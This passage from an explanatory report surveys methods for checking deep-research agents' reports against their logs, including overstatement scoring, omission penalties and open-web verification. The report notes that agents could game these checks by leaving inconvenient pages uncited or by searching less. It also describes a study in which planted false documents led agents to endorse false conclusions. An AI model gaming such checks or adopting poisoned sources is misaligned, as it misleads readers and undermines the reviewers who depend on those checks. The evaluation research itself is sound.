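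The links also help when a source changes. Suppose the operator corrects the cost of the scheme from £2.1 million to £2.6 million. A system without links would have to search the report for affected sentences, or rewrite it and risk losing other content. ClaimWriter can update the changed fact and revise the text that depends on it. Of the update methods Wu compared, it carried the most changed facts into the revised reports and was also more cost-effective. In the bus report, the cost per extra passenger would also have to change, from £8.40 to £10.40, so calculations need links to their inputs too.

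*EviGraph* (2026) applies a stricter rule to an agent that runs experiments and writes papers. Its writer may include an important claim about the current experiments only if a complete chain of validated evidence with no weak step supports it. The writer must keep the claim's scope and qualifiers and must not alter the evidence record. But these rules are prompt instructions, which a model may not always follow.

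Rasheed and colleagues argue for designing research agents this way from the start. They think the main drawback of a fluent report is the time readers spend tracing which passage supports which sentence, and that a check after writing comes too late to stop errors from spreading. The failures described in this section partly support their view, since repair can delete sound claims, damage citations and leave the agent's original choice of sources unchanged. A writer that starts from linked facts avoids much of this repair work.

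A check after writing works on any agent whose log is available. Someone who buys reports from a commercial provider can't replace the provider's writer, and redesigning the writer won't improve reports that organisations already have. A redesigned writer also needs checking, because it can misread a page when extracting a fact and then cite a real source for the wrong fact.

No one has directly compared the two approaches. Mulakkayala and colleagues repaired short answers and counted how many still had any unsupported content, while Wu measured claims in full reports, so their figures aren't comparable. For developers who control the agent, the evidence favours changing the writer first, because ClaimWriter both reduced errors and recovered missing facts. They can then use the log check to find the remaining errors and repair those sentences individually.

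## What the check catches and what passes it

A log check can find only errors that leave a mismatch between the report and the log. Suppose the agent investigating Easton Quay's free buses had also fetched a survey in which most shopkeepers noticed no change in trade. The verdicts below assume that the search finds the right passages and the judge reads them correctly.

| What the report does | Example | Verdict | Does the verdict match the facts? |
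|---|---|---|---|
| Invents a detail | The scheme won a national award | No support in the log | Yes |
| Cites the wrong page | The council's evaluation as the source for the cost | Misattributed | Yes |
| Alters a number | Passenger numbers rose by 42% | Contradicted | Yes |
| Adds true background knowledge | Car traffic fell by 6% | No support in the log | No, if readers take it to mean "false" |
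| Copies a false page faithfully | The scheme cost £2.1 million | Supported | No, the final accounts give £2.6 million |
| Overstates a conclusion | Free buses revived the town centre | Often supported | No |
| Omits evidence | Nothing about the shopkeepers' survey | None | No, the check misses the gap |

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), which tests agents on investment research, found that 10–20% of the agents' claims could not be verified from the citations. One report stated that a British competition investigation into Amazon closed in February 2024, but the government page it cited gives the closing date as 3 November. A log check should label this claim contradicted.

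Another report gave the correct price, $35 billion, for the software company Synopsys's purchase of Ansys, but cited a page the researchers couldn't find. They searched the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and concluded that the page had never existed. An archive can miss pages, so a log would be better evidence of whether the agent had read it. The claim would count as misattributed if another page in the log gave the price, and as unsupported by the log if none did.

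A checker's rules can let even these simple errors through. Under the one-document rule of Zhan and colleagues, the altered 42% would pass if a single blog in the log contained the same wrong figure. A vague invention such as "residents have welcomed the scheme" might pass under their lenient default.

### Overstated conclusions

A judge that stops at the first passage in favour of "Free buses revived the town centre" never reads the shopkeepers' survey.

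SmoothScore, which Singha Roy and colleagues released in October 2026, looks for evidence on both sides of a claim. They use "smoothing" to mean drawing a conclusion from several pieces of evidence that is stronger or broader than the evidence justifies, even though some of the evidence supports at least part of it.

SmoothScore extracts a report's main conclusions, then searches the full text of every cited page twice for each conclusion. The supporting search collects findings that make the conclusion more plausible. The sceptical search collects findings a doubting reader would raise, and tags each as an objection, a limitation the conclusion already includes, or a success for a rival approach that the conclusion doesn't rule out. Without these tags, a carefully worded conclusion could lose marks for its own caveats.

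A model then groups the findings by aspect, meaning the part of the conclusion they concern. For the town centre, with one more invented finding, the result might be:

| Aspect | Supporting search | Sceptical search |
|---|---|---|
| People coming into town | Bus passengers rose by about 24% | Some new passengers used to walk |
| Trade | Cafés reported busier Saturdays | Most shopkeepers noticed no change |

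Grouping lets the judge compare findings about the same thing. The judge is instructed not to decide by counting findings, since several quotations may repeat one result. It then works out the smallest change that would make the conclusion fair, and that change determines the score.

| Score | Smallest change needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat, leaving the conclusion as it is |
| 3 | Change something important, such as the scope or certainty, but keep the general direction |
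| 4 | Narrow the conclusion substantially or present the evidence as mixed |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

The town centre claim would probably score 4, because a fair version would describe mixed signs of recovery. Singha Roy and colleagues treat scores of 3 or more as material overstatement and 4 or 5 as severe.

They scored about 5,700 conclusions from seven systems, using questions from four collections. Each range runs from a system's lowest result to its highest across the collections.

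| System | Materially overstated (3–5) | Severely overstated (4–5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 3–8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| DR Tulu | 59–68% | 7–13% |
| QUEST | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% |

Every system had a rate of at least 22% on every collection. Gemini did worst. Its reports were the longest and usually cited the most pages, but that may not be the reason. Systems that cited more pages tended to overstate more, but among reports by the same system, the number of cited pages made almost no difference.

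Some overstatements combined findings that nobody had tested together. One report claimed that three techniques for making AI models cheaper to run would together prevent "explosions" in response time. Each technique can cut costs in some settings, but none of the evidence covered all three at once. Other reports turned a result from one setting into a general rule, or used phrases such as "definitively proves". Asking the agent which of two approaches was more promising also encouraged overstatement, because it dropped qualifications to justify its choice.

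#### How reliable the scores are

Two of the researchers independently scored 73 claims without knowing which system had written them. They gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 96% of the time. GPT-5, the judge model, gave the same score as the first researcher 56% of the time and was within one point 93% of the time. But that researcher gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that GPT-5 had scored that high. The shares in the table are therefore much less certain than you would expect from how close the scores were.

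The scores also depend on the judge. The first researcher gave Gemini's claims in this sample an average score of 2.71, while GPT-5 gave them 3.04 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave them 4.42. All the judges ranked Luna, DR Tulu and Gemini in the same order, so the ranking is better supported than any particular percentage.

Singha Roy and colleagues tested the evidence searches separately by giving Luna and Sonnet 5 the search results and having them revise their reports. Luna's score on expert-written criteria rose by 4.4 points and Sonnet 5's by 12.0, compared with 0.4 and 1.1 when they revised without extra material. The searches found useful information, but the revised reports were two to three times as long as the originals, which may have helped them meet more criteria.

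#### Evidence outside the cited pages

SmoothScore reads only the pages a report cites. If the Easton Quay agent fetched the shopkeepers' survey but didn't cite it, the sceptical search would miss it, and the claim about the town centre could get a good score. An agent could improve its scores by not citing inconvenient pages.

Running both searches on every page in the log would close this gap but cost more, because SmoothScore makes three model calls for each pair of conclusion and page, two to collect evidence and one to propose aspects. Checking seven conclusions takes 420 calls with 20 cited pages and 2,100 with 100 retrieved pages. A checker could save money by first discarding irrelevant pages with an ordinary passage search.

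A log check that uses only the text the agent received can also pass a conclusion that matches a search snippet but holds only under conditions given elsewhere on the page. Luna opened 95 of the 496 pages it cited on one collection, and Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458. Luna worked mostly from search snippets, which had a median length of 585 characters. To catch missing conditions, the checker should compare the main conclusions with the full cited pages as well as the delivered text.

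Singha Roy and colleagues gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the pages they had cited and told them to match their conclusions to the evidence. The share of conclusions that were materially overstated fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. The full text or the instructions alone had a much smaller effect.

### Omitted evidence

To look for omissions, DeepHalluBench examines the passages that the agent retrieved but apparently didn't use. A program groups passages with similar content and ranks the groups by relevance to the parts of the user's question. A group counts as used if any of its passages supported a claim in the agent's notes or report. The penalty for an ignored group c is

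$P_c = \dfrac{S_c \times N_c}{R_c}$

S is the number of passages in the group, R is its rank, and N is the number of lower-ranked groups the agent used. The penalty is highest when the agent ignores a large, relevant group and uses less relevant ones instead.

Suppose the log on Easton Quay has five groups. The agent used the top group, on passenger numbers, and the three lowest, on timetables, other towns and the operator's history. It ignored the second group, six passages about trade in the town centre. The penalty is

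$\dfrac{6 \times 3}{2} = 9$

Zhan and colleagues add up the penalties and divide by an estimate of the worst possible total. The estimate assumes that the agent ignores the same number of groups, all from the top of the ranking. If the top group has four passages, and the agent ignores it and uses the other four groups, the estimated worst total is 4 × 4 / 1, or 16. The agent's score is then 9/16, or about 0.56 (lower is better).

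The estimate can be too low when group sizes vary. If the top group had only two passages, the estimated worst case would be 8, and the agent would score 1.125, above the intended maximum of 1. Finding the true worst case would mean trying a vast number of combinations. Zhan and colleagues argue that the estimate is usually good enough because about 75% of groups contain only one to three passages.

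On DeepHalluBench's questions, the scores ranged from 0.10 for Salesforce's agent to 0.48 for Grok. Zhan and colleagues suggest that Salesforce's agent did well because it retrieved a narrower range of material. An agent could therefore lower its score by searching less, even if its report became less complete.

#### Whether ignoring a passage is an error

A passage relevant to the question may still repeat something the report already covers, come from a poor source, or contain details the reader doesn't need. Even among the most relevant quarter of groups in each run, the agents ignored 84% of the small ones and 74% of the large ones. Most of these omissions were probably reasonable, since a report that used everything relevant would be unreadable.

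Group size is also a poor guide to importance. Six newspapers might print the same press release, and the sixth copy would change nothing in the report, while a single page with the council's final accounts would change the cost it gives. Yet if the agent ignored the accounts in the same position as the passages about trade, the penalty would be 1 × 3 / 2, or 1.5, instead of 9. The agents' tendency to ignore small groups is therefore more worrying than the penalty suggests.

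The agents also used fewer passages from later searches, even when the later pages were more relevant. Zhan and colleagues interpret this as agents settling too early on what they found first. It could also mean that later searches mostly confirmed what the agents already knew. A reviewer can distinguish the two by looking for late pages that disagree with the report.

The penalty is most useful for choosing which passages to review. For each one, the reviewer should ask whether including it would change a claim or conclusion. The shopkeepers' survey would, unlike another article about busy buses. ClaimProbe's recall measure addresses omission more directly by counting how many of the facts a report needs appear in it.

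### False sources

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* measured how easily agents adopt false conclusions from the pages they read. For each of 100 research tasks, a model wrote documents supporting a false conclusion, and people confirmed from authoritative sources that it was false. The researchers then added these documents to the material agents could retrieve.

Without the misleading documents, none of the reports reached the false conclusions. With one misleading document, 54.7% of reports endorsed its conclusion, averaged over two agent frameworks with three models each. Adding more documents raised the average to at most 61.0%. Reports that only mentioned or disputed the conclusion didn't count. This measurement is reliable, since the judge model agreed with human reviewers on 99.7% of 300 reports.

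With three documents from supposedly authoritative institutions, agents adopted 61.0% of the conclusions in documents that looked like research papers and 37.5% of those in documents that looked like social media posts. Timing mattered more than appearance. They adopted 40.5% of the conclusions when the documents appeared before the research began and 85.5% when the documents appeared just before writing, when the agents had little opportunity to find contrary evidence.

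These rates are for agents that had false documents among their sources, so they don't show how often agents encounter such pages on the real web. The researchers also kept only documents that five models with web access had all identified as misleading. Falsehoods on the web may be harder to recognise, which makes it more worrying that agents adopted these so often.

A log check can't fix this, but a reviewer can use the log to decide where to look. They can list the conclusions that depend on a single page and note any page the agent retrieved shortly before it began writing. Several pages count as one source if they repeat the same original. A layout like a paper's or the name of a prestigious institution is weak evidence that a page is accurate.

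### True claims missing from the log

If the report on Easton Quay mentioned that buses run on roads, a strict checker might find no page in the log that states this and report the sentence as unsupported. That would be accurate, but it would be a poor reason to delete the sentence.

The label "accepted as common knowledge" suits such a sentence, but not a specific figure like the 6% fall in traffic, which few readers could confirm from what they already know. The judge model's confidence doesn't justify the label either, because the judge may have learned the same false fact as the agent.

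Before concluding that the model relied on memory, a reviewer should rule out gaps in the log and evidence split between pages.

The facts that support a conclusion need the most attention. Sang and colleagues used their search graphs to test this on questions with several independent conditions. They scored runs in two ways, by counting remembered facts anywhere in the run and by counting only those used in searches that directly supported the answer. The narrower count ranked a correct run above an incorrect one 84% of the time on one question set and 86% on another, compared with 78% and 77% for the wider count. A remembered fact that only suggests a search may do little harm, because the agent can still find evidence before answering.

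### Predicting a correct answer from the log

Whether an answer is supported and whether it is true are separate questions, but a well-supported answer should be more likely to be right. Sang and colleagues tested how well correctness can be predicted from a log. They gave GPT-5.2 the question, the agent's answer and the full log of the run, and the model had to predict whether the answer was right without using its own knowledge or searching the web.

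The test covered 1,350 runs by five agents on questions with short answers. The published percentages imply these counts:

| GPT-5.2's prediction | Answer was right | Answer was wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 272 | 53 | 325 |
| Wrong | 301 | 724 | 1,025 |
| Total | 573 | 777 | 1,350 |

GPT-5.2 correctly predicted whether an answer was right or wrong 73.8% of the time. Predicting "wrong" every time would have scored 57.6%, so the log contains useful information. When GPT-5.2 predicted that an answer was right, it was correct 83.7% of the time, but it identified only 47.5% of the right answers.

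The instructions probably contributed to this caution, because they required GPT-5.2 to treat every fact as unknown unless the log supported it. An agent that remembered the right answer or found only thin evidence would therefore look unreliable. True background knowledge fails a log check for the same reason.

GPT-5.2 judged answers more accurately with the evidence. When it was given only the question, the answer and the list of searches, it classified 30.4% of the right answers as correct, and its overall accuracy fell to 67.7%.

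Using a score calculated from their graphs, Sang and colleagues identified 75.0% of the right answers and classified 77.6% of all answers correctly. They set the score's cut-off for each agent and question set using other questions whose answers they knew. GPT-5.2 had no such examples, so the comparison favours the graph score. When the graph score predicted that an answer was right, the prediction was correct 73.0% of the time, which is less often than with GPT-5.2.

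Some wrong answers had well-organised evidence. In one run, an agent decided without evidence that a question's clues pointed to the singer Bruno Mars and his duo Silk Sonic. It then gathered more facts about them, even though some of them contradicted the question. The graph score was high because the searches formed a coherent chain. A claim-by-claim log check could also pass accurate facts about Silk Sonic without catching that the duo was the wrong answer. The checker therefore has to treat "this is the act the question describes" as a claim too, and check it against every clue.

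Among 100 cases where the graph score and the correctness of the answer disagreed most clearly, 68 were high-scoring wrong answers and 32 were low-scoring right ones. These right answers often came from long, repetitive searches and less often from memory. All these questions had a single short answer, so the accuracy figures don't measure how well a judge could predict whether the many claims in a long report are true.

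### When to check the open web

An open-web check is useful in four situations:

- A claim has no support in the log, but readers need to know whether it is true.
- An important conclusion depends on one page or on several copies of the same source.
- Pages in the log disagree.
- The fact may have changed since the page appeared.

Huang and colleagues similarly point out that a cited paper may be outdated, disputed or chosen because it agrees with the report. Support from that paper doesn't show what the wider literature has found. In their August 2026 survey, Ding and colleagues found no benchmark that checks the whole chain from claim and citation to source passage and the source's reliability.

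Checking every claim this way takes a lot of work, so *CompareDR* does it only for claims that could affect its judgement of a report. Its verifier reads the cited pages first and runs a limited web search only if they don't settle the claim. It then reports what the evidence covers, and the judge records any open questions. For Easton Quay, a reviewer might check the cost and the effect on traffic but not the start date, which the council's evaluation states directly.

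A failed web search doesn't prove that a claim is false, so *DeepResearchEval* (2026) labels each statement right, wrong or unknown. But its main score is the share of all statements that are right, so a report with 80 right, 5 wrong and 15 unknown statements gets the same 80% as one with 80 right and 20 wrong. The three counts should therefore appear separately.

The new evidence also has to be independent of the old. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* tested a second agent that searched for evidence on each claim and revised the finished report. With one of the frameworks, the second agent lowered the rate of adopting false conclusions from 60–76% to 20–58%, depending on the model. Both agents searched the same collection, which included misleading documents, so the second could find the false evidence again and accept it. For one model, telling the research agent to verify its sources and then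 adding the second agent gave a worse result (62%) than either measure alone (57% and 58%).

The council's final accounts are a better check on the £2.1 million cost of the bus scheme than the operator's annual report or articles that quote it, because the council made the payments. The accounts give £2.6 million.
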